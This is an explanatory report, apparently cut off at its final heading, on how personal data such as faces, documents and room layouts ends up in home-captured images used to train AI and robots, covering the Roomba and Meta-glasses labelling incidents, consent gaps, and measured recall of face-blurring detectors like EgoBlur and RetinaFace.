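# Personal data in images captured at home and used to train AI: how unintended content is detected, hidden and controlled

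## What images from homes contain and how they reach AI training

Home-captured images are photos and video frames recorded inside private homes by a device or a person. Companies and researchers use them to train AI systems, especially housework robots. The images nearly always show more than is needed for training, such as a visitor's face, a bank card on a table or a room that somebody would recognise.

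A person might strap a phone to their forehead and film themselves loading a dishwasher. The developer paying for the video wants to see two hands, a plate and the rack, but the same frame could also show a child half out of the picture, an addressed envelope on the worktop, a clinic appointment on the wall calendar and an inbox on a laptop screen. The oven door could reflect the face of the person filming. A church tower and a row of shops visible through the window may be enough for a patient stranger to work out the street.

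Unintended content is anything in an image captured at home that reveals something about a person or household and that the collector did not need for the task. A person who films with a phone worn on the body is called the wearer, and the video is egocentric, meaning it shows the scene from the wearer's point of view. A bystander is someone who appears in the footage but is neither its owner nor a consenting participant. Children, visitors, flatmates and cleaners are often bystanders.

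Much of what home images contain is personal data, which EU law defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. (The law mostly does not cover snapshots a family takes for its own use.) The word "identifiable" makes the definition broad. A church tower in a photo does not identify anyone by itself, but combined with a first name on a calendar, it might. *More than Meets the Eye* (Akcay, Rao et al., 2025) shows how much one picture can reveal by labelling a photo from a public dataset with what a human observer and commercial AI tools could infer by combining its cues.

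### Where the images come from

Robot vacuums with cameras photograph floors to avoid obstacles, and also capture anyone standing there. Newer home robots have cameras mounted higher up. Tau Robotics, a San Francisco startup that hires out a humanoid cleaner for $30 an hour, puts cameras on its robots' heads and both wrists, according to KTVU's *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city* (2026). Fortune (2025) reported that when a chore is too hard for Neo, 1X's home robot, a company employee in a virtual-reality headset can take over its body and cameras. These fleets are still small. Tau had eight humanoids in August 2026, most for development, and the experts in CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* expect wider adoption to take years.

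Smart glasses record whatever the wearer faces, and other people in the room may not notice that the glasses have a camera. Fixed home cameras record the same view all day, along with anyone who enters it, including people who have never seen the camera's settings.

People paid to film their own chores supply far more footage than the robots do. The training-data company Micro1 receives more than 160,000 hours of footage a month from about 4,000 people in 71 countries, according to Yang's *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future*. The delivery company DoorDash pays couriers for clips of tasks such as loading a dishwasher, according to Bloomberg Law's *DoorDash's New Paid Gigs Turn Couriers Into AI, Robot Trainers* (2026). *To train robots, AI companies are paying people in India* (Hadid, 2026) describes men and women across India doing similar work.

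Research datasets are the remaining source, and some hold more home footage than their descriptions suggest. *HubEgo-100K* (Amirian, Sprecher and colleagues, 2026) describes 10,124 hours of egocentric video of skilled work, 83% of it in "workplace settings". But those settings include trades done in homes, such as sewing at a home table or a repair in a client's house. Together with the household hours, these bring the share of footage filmed inside homes to about 44%. Other collections began as requests for help. VizWiz-Priv contains photos that blind people took, together with the questions they asked about them. Because they could not see the photos, they had little chance of noticing private items in the background, such as a pill bottle.

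### Why developers want real homes

Robots that learn by imitation do badly in rooms unlike the ones they trained on, so developers want data from real kitchens, even though using a mock kitchen in a laboratory would keep children and mail out of the images. Amirian and colleagues review the evidence, including an experiment by Fanqi Lin and colleagues in which a robot learning to pour water scored 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1 after training in one environment and 0.74 after training in sixteen. Extra demonstrations stopped helping at about 50 for each pairing of environment and object. In another experiment, the robot model π0.5 trained on data from between 3 and 104 locations, with the number of samples held fixed. Its success in homes it had never encountered generally rose with the number of locations, and the 104-location version did nearly as well as a model trained in the test homes.

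If those results hold for video of people, they give developers a reason to seek footage from more homes, which is awkward for privacy. After a few dozen demonstrations in one kitchen, more footage of it adds little compared with footage of another kitchen. A developer would rather have twenty minutes from each of ten thousand households than days from each of a few hundred well-briefed volunteers. HubEgo-100K already fits this pattern, as 12,227 people recorded it and the median contributor supplied 21 minutes.

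That condition matters because several of the studies varied demonstrations made with robots or hand-held grippers. Amirian and colleagues also report a contrary result from *Ego Guidance* (Long, Ma and colleagues, 2026). When a robot model was trained on robot data and egocentric video together, more varied scenes brought no consistent gain if the number of clips stayed the same. Even so, buyers seem convinced that variety is useful. The head of Memories.ai, a startup that sells first-person video, told Shao (*In the Race for Robot Training Data*, 2026) that two people making coffee in different kitchens supply useful variation even though the task is identical. The founder of another data company told Yang that some customers pay extra for footage from US households because Indian kitchens and brooms look so different from American ones.

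### From the camera to the trained model

An image passes through up to seven stages, though projects reorder them and skip some. Each later stage generally leaves fewer chances to remove content from the image.

| Stage | What happens | What can still come out |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | A camera records the room | Anything: someone can shut a door or turn the envelope over |
| On-device processing | The device compresses the video and sometimes analyses it | Whatever the device can detect, before anyone else has a copy |
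| Upload | A copy moves to the collector's storage | Whole recordings, if the person checks them before sending |
| Automatic filtering | Software discards useless footage and may look for private content | Regions, frames or clips, though the collector has already received the original |
| Labelling | People or models mark what the images show | Material that a labeller reports, after the labeller has seen it |
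| Training | A model learns from the images | Images from future training, but not their influence on a finished model |
| Release | The dataset or model goes to outsiders | Anything before publication, very little afterwards |

Much of the personal data in an image depends on the camera's lens and where the camera is allowed to go. Egocentric rigs use wide lenses to keep the hands in view as the head moves, and the median diagonal field of view in HubEgo-100K is 114 degrees. These lenses also capture unintended content, such as a calendar or a child. Keeping the camera out of a room is more reliable than removing personal data from the images afterwards. Tau's robots stay out of bedrooms and bathrooms unless the customer opts in, and customers can also put other rooms, areas or objects off limits. However, the company's promise concerns where the operator takes the robot, and a camera in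 a hallway can still record a bedroom through an open door.

Processing images on the device can protect people's privacy, but sometimes it only reduces file size. Google states that Face Match, which lets the camera on its Nest Hub Max smart display recognise users, sends the company no video or images after setup. *Ego-OSCAR* (Palanisamy, Rathore and colleagues, 2026) describes a headset, built for about $200, that compresses video on board from 70–80 gigabytes an hour to 12–14. The headset does not detect faces, so any visitors it films appear unobscured in the video sent to the server.

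Most filtering after upload selects footage for its usefulness in training rather than to protect privacy. Long and colleagues started with 3,976 hours of first-person video and kept the 975 hours in which the camera was steady and a hand was visible. Training on the raw clips had given worse results than using no human video. Such a filter probably discards many of the moments when the wearer looks around the room, which incidentally helps privacy, but it does not remove or hide an envelope lying beside the wearer's hands.

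HubEgo-100K adds a separate privacy step in which review models check one frame every 2 to 6 seconds for children, other people's faces and private text (documents, screens, cards and licence plates). The pipeline cuts every frame flagged for a child, and any run of two or more frames flagged for a face or private text, with a margin of five seconds. If only a single frame is flagged for a face or private text, the pipeline withholds the whole segment.

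People still take part in labelling, although models now write many of the labels. Footage from cluttered kitchens often shows subtle hand movements and partly hidden objects, and an Nvidia product director told Shao that human review remains essential in both cases.

Deleting footage achieves much less after a model has trained on it. Tau tells customers that "there is no separate, sanitized copy" and that its models learn from the footage as recorded, including unblurred faces. Customers can ask the company to delete the footage of a visit. Once that footage has entered a model's training pipeline, however, Tau says it will not use it again but cannot "un-train" the model, KTVU reported. The effect of a deletion request therefore depends on whether it arrives before the next training run, and customers do not control when that happens.

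Research groups often remove or hide personal content just before releasing a dataset. Palanisamy and colleagues acknowledge that household members and visitors appear in their 550 hours of mostly residential video, and they use software to blur faces and screens before publishing it. *EgoTools* (2026), a dataset about tool use, reviews sensitive or accidental content at this stage, excludes material judged unsuitable, and withholds some components until their privacy review is complete. These steps protect the people filmed from members of the public who download the data, but not from anyone who handled the video earlier.

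### Four kinds of unintended content

The kitchen frame contains four kinds of content: people, readable text, private objects and the room itself. No single tool handles all four, because each reveals personal information in a different way.

People are the most familiar example of personal data in these images, and software for finding faces is well established and works well by the standards of this field. The difficulty in a home is deciding whose face it is. A face detector does not distinguish between a camera wearer reflected in an oven door, who agreed to the recording, and a child who did not. People can also be recognised without a visible face, from behind or by a tattoo.

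Kitchens are full of text, on cereal boxes, oven dials and tea towels, but almost none of it is personal. Finding text is easier for a program than reading it and judging whether it concerns a person, sometimes from only a few sharp frames in footage blurred by the camera wearer's head movement.

A private object is a thing that carries personal information, such as a letter, bank card, pill bottle or screen. The group overlaps with text, but a pill bottle hints at an illness even when nobody can read the label, so blurring the words is not enough. Software usually learns to find these things by category, from examples, and the lists are short. VizWiz-Priv has 23 private categories, and VISPR-Redacted, a set of public photos with their private regions marked, has 24. An object on nobody's list tends to get through. (Akcay and colleagues use a broader term, "privacy-sensitive object", which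 takes in faces and names as well.)

A room's layout, its tiles and the view from its window can identify a household, but they are hard to blur selectively because they are spread over the whole picture and have no clear outline. Blurring the room would also remove the variety that makes the footage valuable to developers. Protection therefore has to come mainly from leaving rooms unrecorded or limiting who receives the video.

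### Detectors, recall and precision

For the first three groups, the usual tool is a detector, a model that marks where in an image a given kind of thing appears, typically with a box. A vision-language model instead takes images and text and produces text, so a developer can ask whether a frame shows a document with somebody's name on it without training the model on a "document with a name" category. It often locates the document less precisely than a detector does, which matters when the next step is to blur it.

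Two numbers describe how well a detector does. Call a correct find a true positive (TP), a wrong find a false positive (FP) and a missed item a false negative (FN). Then:

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

A detector's recall is the share of target items it finds, and its precision is the share of its detections that are correct. Suppose a batch of kitchen images contains 50 addressed envelopes. The detector marks 60 places, and 45 of them are addressed envelopes. Its recall is 45/50, or 90%, and its precision is 45/60, or 75%.

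The 5 misses leave five home addresses in a training set, and the people who live there may never find out. The 15 false positives blur things like cereal boxes, which a developer can make up for by collecting more video. People who work on privacy therefore care most about recall, the share of private items that the detector finds.

Personal information is harder to hide in video than in a single image. At 30 frames per second, an envelope in view for one second has to be blurred in all 30 frames, since one clear frame is enough to read it. If a detector had a 90% chance of finding the envelope in each frame, independently of the others, it would find it in all 30 only about 4% of the time. Real misses cluster, because a problem such as glare on the paper spoils several frames in a row, so the true figure would be higher than 4% but still well below 90%.

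If a single flag instead causes the whole segment to be withheld, the detector needs to succeed only once. With the same 90% chance per frame and three inspected frames, it would miss the envelope entirely about once in a thousand times. The main weakness is then the sampling. At 30 frames a second, inspecting one frame every 2 to 6 seconds means checking only one in 60 to 180, and an envelope that appears only between inspected frames never reaches the detector.

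Precision still matters because false positives remove useful training data. A detector that marked every pixel as private would have perfect recall but leave nothing to train on, and one that mistakes a hand for a face blurs the movement the robot was supposed to learn.

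## How hired labellers come to see private scenes

A detector learns to recognise a shelf or an envelope from images in which somebody has already marked these objects. Labellers, who are paid to view images and record what they show, do much of this marking. Strangers may therefore see images from a camera in someone's home, and the household usually doesn't know who they are or which country they work in.

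Journalists have twice traced images from inside homes to labellers' screens. The first set came from test versions of a robot vacuum in 2020, and the second from Meta's smart glasses in 2026. The makers of both devices said they filtered the images to protect privacy before labellers saw them.

### The work and who does it

The most basic labelling task is to draw a box around an object and pick its name from a list. Workers in Nairobi did this with footage from Meta's glasses, according to Help Net Security's *Workers reviewing Meta Ray-Ban footage encounter users’ intimate moments*. They also described and categorised what the images and videos showed, The Decoder reported. Describing a scene exposes more of it to the labeller than drawing boxes does, because a labeller can box a chair by glancing at one corner of the frame but has to watch a whole clip to describe it.

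Labellers are sometimes asked to mark more objects than the product seems to need. A robot vacuum has to recognise socks and pet mess, but the labellers who worked on iRobot's images also marked cabinets, kitchen counters and shelves, according to part of an MIT Technology Review report reposted in Kowatek's *A Roomba recorded a woman on the toilet*. These labels help a robot make sense of a whole room, but labellers can't add them if each image is cropped to the floor before it is sent out, which would have been an easy way to protect privacy.

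When models write the labels, people handle the images that are difficult for the models, such as footage from cluttered kitchens. Letters and pill bottles also tend to lie about in those kitchens, so the images people see may be more revealing on average, although this is a guess.

Camera makers seldom employ labellers themselves. They hire labelling firms, which recruit workers wherever wages are low. Scale AI, a San Francisco firm, used freelancers in Venezuela to label the vacuum images, while Sama, the firm Meta hired, used its own employees in Nairobi. A camera's owner deals only with its maker and has no say in which labelling firm the maker hires or whom that firm recruits.

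Even the labelling firm may not know who is viewing the images. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in worker accounts for AI training jobs, including work for Outlier, which Scale AI owns. Someone who buys an account can view the images under a confidentiality agreement that another person signed.

### The Roomba images

iRobot was developing the Roomba J7, a vacuum that uses a front camera to recognise obstacles, and needed pictures of real floors. It placed development units in the homes of employees and paid volunteers in North America, Europe and Asia. The robots sent images to iRobot's servers, and iRobot passed them to labelling firms, including Scale AI. In the autumn of 2020, labellers in Venezuela posted some of them in private groups on Facebook and the chat service Discord, according to PetaPixel's *Robot Vacuum Took Photo of Woman on Toilet* (2022).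 MIT Technology Review obtained 15 screenshots and broke the story in December 2022.

Most of the pictures showed ordinary household scenes from a low angle. The exceptions included a series of video stills of a young woman on the toilet and a picture of a boy of about eight or nine sprawled on a hallway floor with his face visible. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Screenshots from Roomba video recording of a woman on the toilet* (2022) reproduces the magazine's descriptions.

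The labellers do not seem to have meant any harm. Eileen Guo, who reported the story, explained in Marketplace's *How private images captured by a robot vacuum ended up online* (2023) that they wanted help identifying strange shapes in homes very unlike their own. Freelance labellers have no colleagues nearby to ask, so they take such questions to online groups.

Guo also described a note on the screenshot of the woman, with instructions not to tag the image because it was there only for context. Labellers were sent the most intimate picture in the set even though they didn't need to label it.

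iRobot said it had shared more than two million images with Scale AI and an unknown number with other labelling firms, according to Security Intelligence. (AdGuard's *This sucks* gives two million as the total for all the contractors.) Fifteen pictures out of two million is about one in 133,000. That figure is a minimum for the leak, since it counts only what reached the magazine, whose interviews with labellers and researchers suggested that other images had probably got out too.

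iRobot confirmed that the 15 images were its own. It said it had told the people in them about the leak, and it ended its contract with Scale AI. The company also said that it removed images of naked or otherwise compromised users before sharing data, AdGuard reported, but it did not explain how the woman on the toilet got past that filter. When Guo asked what it was doing to prevent another leak, it did not answer. Her impression was that iRobot objected to the pictures appearing online and saw nothing wrong in showing people's faces to contractors. Its chief executive, Colin Angle, defended the sharing as necessary for training the robots to recognise objects.

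### What the testers had agreed to

iRobot's main defence was consent. The pictures came from "paid data collectors and employees" who had signed agreements, it said, and each development robot carried a sticker warning that it was recording video.

Nearly a dozen people who had tested iRobot products between 2019 and 2022 then contacted MIT Technology Review to dispute this. The magazine's *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023) examines the paperwork they shared. The main agreement, about 1,300 words long, let iRobot use testers' images for "internal training, including machine learning and object detection", and iRobot promised to vet its vendors and bind them to strict confidentiality. None of the agreements they shared explicitly mentioned that other people would look at the images.

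A spokesman for iRobot replied that tests meant to collect images for labelling had additional terms. He also said the company could not be sure that these testers had taken part in the project behind the leak. iRobot had refused to release the agreements for the 15 images, citing legal reasons, so outsiders could not check whether the additional terms were any clearer.

The testers differed in how misled they felt. Greg, an engineer who estimated that he had tested more than 50 products, expected people to look only at images that the software could not handle. B, who had received a $30 gift card for three months of daily data collection, had assumed that staff "within a company" would tag the photos. Igor, who works in IT for a bank, understood that people would tag video from inside his home and thought iRobot had disclosed this responsibly, but he objected to a system that let a contractor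 export the images.

Two of these three men work in technology. If they had to fill in the gaps from their own knowledge of AI training, a typical household would probably have understood less.

The agreement also encouraged testers to clear the robot's path of anything sensitive, "including children". Parents would have found this hard to keep up, because the robots ran several times a week for weeks. beSpacific quotes Dennis Giese, who studies the security of robot vacuums, as saying that they drive around the home "and you have no way to control that". Albert Fox Cahn of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a privacy group, told MIT Technology Review that the arrangement left one person to consent for everyone in the house.

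### Meta's glasses

Meta says ordinary photos and videos taken with its glasses stay on the wearer's device unless the wearer shares them. Wearers can also switch on cloud storage, which keeps copies on Meta's servers for 30 days, though Meta says it does not train on them. But when a wearer asks the built-in assistant about something in view, the glasses send an image to Meta, which stores it. Contractors review and label some of these images to train Meta's AI, according to Engadget's *Are Ray-Ban Meta glasses a privacy risk?* (2026).

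The Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten, working with the Kenyan freelance journalist Naipanoi Lepapa, found some of those contractors at Sama. They published their investigation on 27 February 2026, according to TechCabal's *Kenyan workers training Meta’s AI glasses* (2026). Workers told them of clips in which people undressed, used the toilet, had sex or entered credit card details, according to WeeTracker's *Meta’s Smart Glasses Send Intimate User Footage To Kenyan Contractors, Investigation Finds* (2026). One said, "We see everything – from living rooms to naked bodies." Another doubted that the people in the clips realised what was happening, saying "if they knew they wouldn't be recording" (Fortune, 2026). The newspapers also reported that software was supposed to blur faces before labellers saw the footage, but some faces stayed visible.

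iRobot confirmed that its leaked pictures were genuine, but the account of Sama's work relies on what workers told reporters, and outsiders have not seen the clips. Still, several workers gave similar accounts, and Meta has not disputed that contractors review this material. Meta said it takes steps to filter the data and to "help prevent identifying information from being reviewed", but gave no figure for how much gets through. Its statement and the workers' accounts could both be true if the filter catches most private content but misses some.

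Published accounts do not establish how such clips came to be recorded. Few people would deliberately use an assistant during sex, so some wearers may have triggered it by accident or left it running in Live AI, a mode for holding a conversation about whatever the camera captures. The accounts also differ on whether wearers had a choice. Fortune attributed the footage to people who had opted in to sharing data for training, while The Decoder reported that users could not turn the processing off. The Decoder's version looks more likely, because Meta did not introduce an opt-out until September.

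The glasses have a small light that comes on when the wearer takes a photo or video, which Meta says it never sees by default. On newer models, the light stays off when the assistant uses the camera, so other people in the room get no warning of images that may go to Meta's contractors. On the first Ray-Ban Meta glasses, from 2023, the light still comes on for every use of the camera. Meta's *Bystander Privacy* (2025) argues that people would stop noticing a light that blinked through every conversation with the assistant, and promises to protect them instead by steps such as "removing key identifiable information".

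Meta ended its contract with Sama less than two months after the investigation appeared, according to Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026). On 16 April Sama gave 1,108 employees six days' notice of redundancy. Meta said Sama did not meet its standards but did not specify which ones. Sama replied that Meta had never told it of any failure. According to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract*, Naftali Wambalo, a co-founder of the Africa Tech Workers Movement, accused Meta of punishing the workers for talking, and Meta did not respond to the accusation. The timing fits his claim but does not prove it. Changing contractors does not by itself reduce labellers' exposure to private scenes.

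### The September setting

In late September 2026, Meta made a change that does affect what labellers see. It began to let wearers of its glasses opt out of having images captured by the AI assistant used for training, as Bell reported in *Meta will stop training its AI on 'visual data'* (2026). When the setting "Store visual data from AI experiences" is off, Meta says it does not store these images, show them to reviewers or train on them. Reminders based on what the glasses have captured may then work less well, but people who use the glasses mainly for music and calls lose nothing.

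The News International's *Are strangers reviewing photos from your Meta glasses?* (2026) describes several gaps in the setting. The setting applies only to future captures, not to anything Meta has already processed. It does not cover voice recordings, images that people send to the assistant through Messenger or Instagram, or metadata, which includes the AI's text descriptions of images. Meta could therefore discard a picture of somebody's bedroom and still keep a written description of it.

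This description of the setting comes entirely from Meta. Reporters can confirm that the setting exists, but they would need access to Meta's servers or contractors to confirm what it does.

### Filming chores for pay

Someone who films their own dishwashing for Micro1 or DoorDash has more control over what is recorded than a Roomba tester, because they hold the camera and know when it is on. They can clear the worktop first, or film the task again if a flatmate walks in. The flatmate, however, relies on the judgement of someone who is paid for the footage.

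A full-time reviewer could watch about 160 hours of video a month at normal speed, so Micro1 would need about a thousand reviewers to watch its 160,000 monthly hours once. A buyer of footage on that scale has to rely on samples or software, as the much smaller HubEgo-100K already does.

Human review also creates the exposure it is meant to limit, because a reviewer who rejects a clip for showing a child has already seen the child. Privacy in paid filming therefore depends heavily on the instructions people get beforehand and on whether they can watch and delete a clip before uploading it. Instructions alone can be weak protection, as with iRobot's agreement, which also asked people to keep sensitive things out of view.

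### What would have protected the people in the pictures

In the iRobot case, strangers saw intimate pictures, and some of them passed the pictures on. The reporting on the Sama case describes only the viewing. Most of the usual safeguards address only one of these two problems.

Contracts meant to stop images from spreading had already failed at iRobot. Posting the pictures broke the labellers' agreement, and the head of Hive, a competitor of Scale AI, said that such rules are hard to enforce, according to HotHardware's *It Sucks When Your Robot Vac Records You On The Toilet*. A contract also cannot stop labellers from seeing the images, because labelling requires viewing them. At Sama, confidentiality agreements discouraged workers from talking about what they saw, and the wearers learned that people in Nairobi were watching only because some workers broke those agreements.

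The contract with the testers could have said in one plain sentence that contractors abroad would look at the pictures. People like Greg and B could then have based their decision on accurate information. Jessica Vitak, an information scientist at the University of Maryland, told MIT Technology Review that testers should also have been warned about what might go wrong. Such a warning would not have helped the boy in the hallway if an adult signed for him.

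Secure viewing rooms would probably have prevented the Roomba leak, in which Venezuelan freelancers posted screenshots to ask what was in them. In such a room, labellers leave their phones outside and work on computers that cannot save or send images. This also cuts them off from the groups where they get help, so the firm has to answer their questions itself. A help channel inside the labelling software might have prevented much of the leak even without a secure room. Neither measure would have helped the people in Meta's footage.

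Labelling by models could reduce the first problem, because no person sees a picture that only software processes. It was not a realistic option for iRobot in 2020, when the company was collecting images because its models could not yet recognise what was in them. By 2026 Meta could have used models for much of the routine work. People would still have checked the images that the model could not label reliably, and these seem likely to include dim or oddly angled clips from a pair of glasses on a bedside table.

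An opt-out like Meta's would have kept some wearers' images away from Sama if it had existed earlier. But it helps only people who know they have something to opt out of, and the worker Fortune quoted thought the people in the clips did not know. A partner walking out of the bathroom could not have used it, because only the wearer can change the setting.

Of these measures, only filtering before labelling could have protected everyone in the pictures while still giving labellers images to work on. Both companies said they did this, but the protection depends on how many intimate images the filter catches. Suppose that one in every thousand of iRobot's two million images showed something intimate. A very good filter, with 99% recall, would remove 1,980 of those 2,000 images and send the other 20 to the labellers.

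Stricter deletion rules remove more private images. iRobot says that the Roombas it sells delete any image in which they detect a person. With a working detector, the same rule on the development units would have removed the images of both the woman and the boy. But robots learn to detect people from pictures of people, and the development units were meant to collect training pictures. iRobot could have staged those pictures with consenting adults and deleted the rest. It could also have deleted every image it did not want labelled, which would have removed the image of the woman on the toilet without any detector.

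Meta's images were harder to filter because wearers point their glasses at almost anything. Blurring faces is the most common first step, but even if it had worked on every frame, the workers in Nairobi would still have seen naked bodies and bank cards.

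## Finding faces and telling bystanders from subjects

Developers who redact home footage (find private content in it and make that content unreadable) usually start with faces, because free software for finding them is easy to get. How well that software works depends heavily on the camera. *EgoBlur* (Raina, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2023) reports that a free detector called RetinaFace missed two faces in a thousand in videos made for checking whether AI works equally well for different groups of people, but about one in ten in colour footage from Meta's research glasses. *RoboCap-10k* (Hughes, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports that RetinaFace missed three in four faces in footage from cameras mounted on workers' hats.

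### From one frame to a whole video

A full system for hiding faces in video works in six steps:

1. A detector examines each frame and draws a box around anything that resembles a face. It gives each box a score for how likely it is to be one.
2. The software discards boxes that score below a threshold, which the developer chooses.
3. It links boxes that seem to show the same face in successive frames into a track.
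4. It fills the gaps in each track, working forwards and backwards from the frames where the detector found the face.
5. It enlarges each box a little, in case the box cuts off a chin or an ear.
6. It passes the boxes to a program that blurs or covers what is inside them.

EgoBlur, which Meta developed for its Aria research glasses and releases for free, is a standard tool for the first two steps. For example, *InFlux++* (Liang, Kha-Uong and colleagues, 2026), whose videos include people cooking and doing laundry, runs modified versions of RetinaFace and EgoBlur on every frame. To train the 2023 version of EgoBlur, Raina and colleagues ran RetinaFace over a large collection of images and used the faces it marked as training labels. This spared labellers from looking at the faces, but any face RetinaFace missed was also missing from the labels.

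The second version, EgoBlur Gen 2, starts from the first and adds 250,000 images, according to Meta's *EgoBlur* documentation. Of these, 160,000 came from Aria glasses, but they contain only 24,000 of the 316,000 marked faces, or about 8%. The detector probably learns from the glasses footage mostly what is not a face, such as a hand or a round lamp seen from head height.

*EgoBlur* Gen 2 has a separate default threshold for each of the five cameras on the glasses. It draws rectangles around faces but does not follow a face from one frame to the next, so developers have to add tracking themselves. According to Meta's *EgoBlur* page, one colour image takes about 21 milliseconds on a graphics processor and 1.5 seconds on an ordinary processor. An hour of video at 30 frames a second would therefore take about 38 minutes on a graphics processor and 45 hours on an ordinary one, which helps explain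 why face blurring usually happens on a server. Meta has measured Gen 2's accuracy only on Aria footage, so developers have to test it again on video from a head-mounted phone.

Weerasinghe, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *EgoEMS*, found that EgoBlur alone was not enough for their footage, about 20 hours of simulated medical emergencies filmed with cameras on the responders' chests. They added a second pass for the faces that EgoBlur can miss when they are side-on or partly hidden. Grounding DINO, which detects whatever a typed prompt names, searches the video for "face". SAM2, which follows objects through a video, then traces each face forwards and backwards and marks its outline. An outline has an advantage over a rectangle in footage of people working because it covers less of a hand that passes in front of a face.

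People then checked every video and corrected the software's mistakes, which is practical for 20 hours of footage but not for a collection as large as Micro1's.

### The RoboCap-10k test

RoboCap-10k, published in November 2026, is a collection of 10,000 hours of video recorded by people at work in 11 countries. The workers wore a hat with six cameras, and the footage often shows customers, coworkers and passers-by. Hughes and colleagues trained their own face detector on about 1,000 hours of this video in which people had marked the faces, then compared it with RetinaFace on 1,336 faces from sessions not used for training.

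A detector's recall depends on its threshold, so Hughes and colleagues compared the two detectors at the same rate of false positives, first 0.05 per frame (one in every 20 frames) and then 0.2 (one in every five).

| Recall | Own detector, 0.05 | RetinaFace, 0.05 | Own detector, 0.2 | RetinaFace, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All faces | 77.3% | 25.1% | 87.7% | 29.8% |
| Small faces (24–32 pixels) | 51.1% | 1.4% | 69.8% | 6.5% |
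| Outer quarter of the image | 71.2% | 15.8% | 85.1% | 18.1% |
| The hat's "eye" cameras | 78.9% | 1.7% | 88.8% | 2.5% |

RetinaFace did badly because detectors like it learn from photographs taken at eye level. A camera on a hat films many faces from above, and its fisheye lens stretches those near the edge of the picture. Other faces are far away, half hidden behind a tool or a hand, or blurred by the wearer's head movements. The new detector does much better in these conditions, but it was trained on footage from the same hat, so the test does not show how well it would work with a different camera.

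Even these figures slightly overstate the detector's accuracy. A detection counted as correct if the area shared by the detector's box and the true box was at least 30% of the area they covered together, so a box that covers only 30% of a face can pass. When Hughes and colleagues raised the requirement to 50%, their detector's recall at the stricter threshold fell from 77.3% to 73.4%, which means about 50 of its boxes had an overlap between 30% and 50%. Enlarging the boxes helps cover more of these faces, but the RoboCap-10k pipeline enlarges them by only 15%, to keep the blur off nearby hands.

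### What a lower threshold costs

Hughes and colleagues released their videos at the stricter setting, 0.05 false positives a frame, to avoid blurring hands and the objects they hold.

Their recall and precision figures imply that, at the stricter setting, the detector found about 1,033 of the 1,336 test faces, missed 303, and drew about 85 boxes on things that were not faces. The looser setting would have missed only 164 faces but drawn about 342 wrong boxes, nearly two more for each extra face found.

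At 30 frames a second, the stricter setting produces about 90 false positives a minute from each camera and the looser one about 360. If each false positive fell in a different frame and on a hand, the stricter setting would spoil a twentieth of the frames and the looser one a fifth. The real damage would be smaller, since some false positives fall on a wall or a shelf.

For video of homes, where a missed face does more harm than a blurred hand, the looser setting looks like the better choice.

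### Why tracking does not rescue every face

The RoboCap-10k test scores the detector on single frames. The released videos also went through tracking, which can cover a face in a frame where the detector missed it, as long as the detector found that face in at least one other frame. The videos therefore probably show fewer faces than the test suggests.

Suppose a visitor walks past a doorway and their face is in view for five frames, a sixth of a second. With 77.3% recall, the detector has a 22.7% chance of missing the face in each frame. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing all five would be 0.227⁵, or about 1 in 1,700.

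But misses cluster, because a face that is small or near the edge of the lens usually stays that way in the next frame. Suppose instead that three-quarters of faces are easy and the detector finds them 95% of the time, while a quarter are hard and it finds them 24% of the time. The average recall is still about 77%, but a hard face now has about a one in four chance of being missed in all five frames (0.76⁵). Across all faces the chance is about 6%, a hundred times the first estimate.

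Tracking therefore works well when the detector briefly loses a face, but badly when it can hardly detect the face in the first place. In a home, small children's faces may often be this hard to detect, because an adult wearing a camera on their head films them from above.

Tracking can also carry an error into later frames. If the detector mistakes a fist for a face in one frame, the software may follow the fist and blur it for several seconds. A developer can limit this by requiring two or three detections before accepting a track, but then a face that the detector finds only once stays visible.

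### Measurements from homes

RoboCap-10k contains very little household activity, and measurements from homes are scarce. The closest comes from Greene, Balas and colleagues (2024), in *The Visual Experience Dataset*, who collected more than 240 hours of everyday egocentric video. It includes cooking and other household activities, and much of it was filmed by the researchers and their close contacts during the Covid-19 pandemic. RetinaFace found more than 99% of the faces in 150 typical frames, and more than 87% in about 3,000 of the most difficult cases. (The paper calls these 3,000 "sessions", but the dataset has only 717 sessions, so they were probably frames.)

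These results are much better than RetinaFace's 25% on the hat footage. Results on ordinary home video may well be closer to these, because the hat has unusually wide lenses and Hughes and colleagues chose thresholds that kept false positives rare. But 150 frames is a small sample. A detector that missed 2% of faces would still find 150 in a row about one time in twenty. The figures also mix homes with streets and parks, where people tend to be further away.

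EgoBlur's results on Aria footage suggest where it is likely to miss faces at home. Raina and colleagues had people mark 23,242 faces in this footage, and EgoBlur found 93.8% of those in colour images and 89.9% of those in greyscale ones. In poor light, it found 85.4% in colour and 75.8% in greyscale. For faces cut off by the edge of the picture, it found only 43.0% in colour and 50.2% in greyscale. Someone standing beside the wearer in a narrow kitchen is very likely to be partly out of the picture, so this weakness probably matters more at home than outdoors.

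The Aria figures may also overstate the detectors' performance. Raina and colleagues measured average recall, which normally counts every box that a detector proposes, including low-scoring ones that a threshold used in practice would discard.

### Age and skin tone

If a face detector misses some groups more often than others, those groups get less privacy. Raina and colleagues tested for this on Casual Conversations v2, a set of videos with skin tone labels and participants' self-reported age and gender. EgoBlur missed between 0.1% and 0.3% of faces at every skin tone. MediaPipe, a fast detector from Google, missed 1.3% of faces with the lightest of ten skin tones and 3.4% of those with the darkest. EgoBlur's accuracy varied slightly with age. It missed 0.8% of the faces of people aged 70 to 75 and about 0.2% in most younger groups.

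This is good evidence that EgoBlur has no large bias on easy footage, but weaker evidence about difficult footage. MediaPipe found about 99% of the faces in Casual Conversations but only 53% in the colour Aria footage, so a high score on the first does not reliably predict a high score on the second. A gap between groups could be hidden when nearly every face is easy to find, but appear in a dim hallway. Raina and colleagues broke down the Aria results by lighting and by how much of the face was visible, but not by skin tone or age.

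The EgoBlur age results include no one under 18, which is a serious gap for a tool that people use on home video. Greene and colleagues included children in their study and found that most of the detectors they tried did worse on children's faces and on the faces of people who were not white. They chose RetinaFace because it performed well across age and race, but they report only its overall scores.

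### Missed faces in a web-scale dataset

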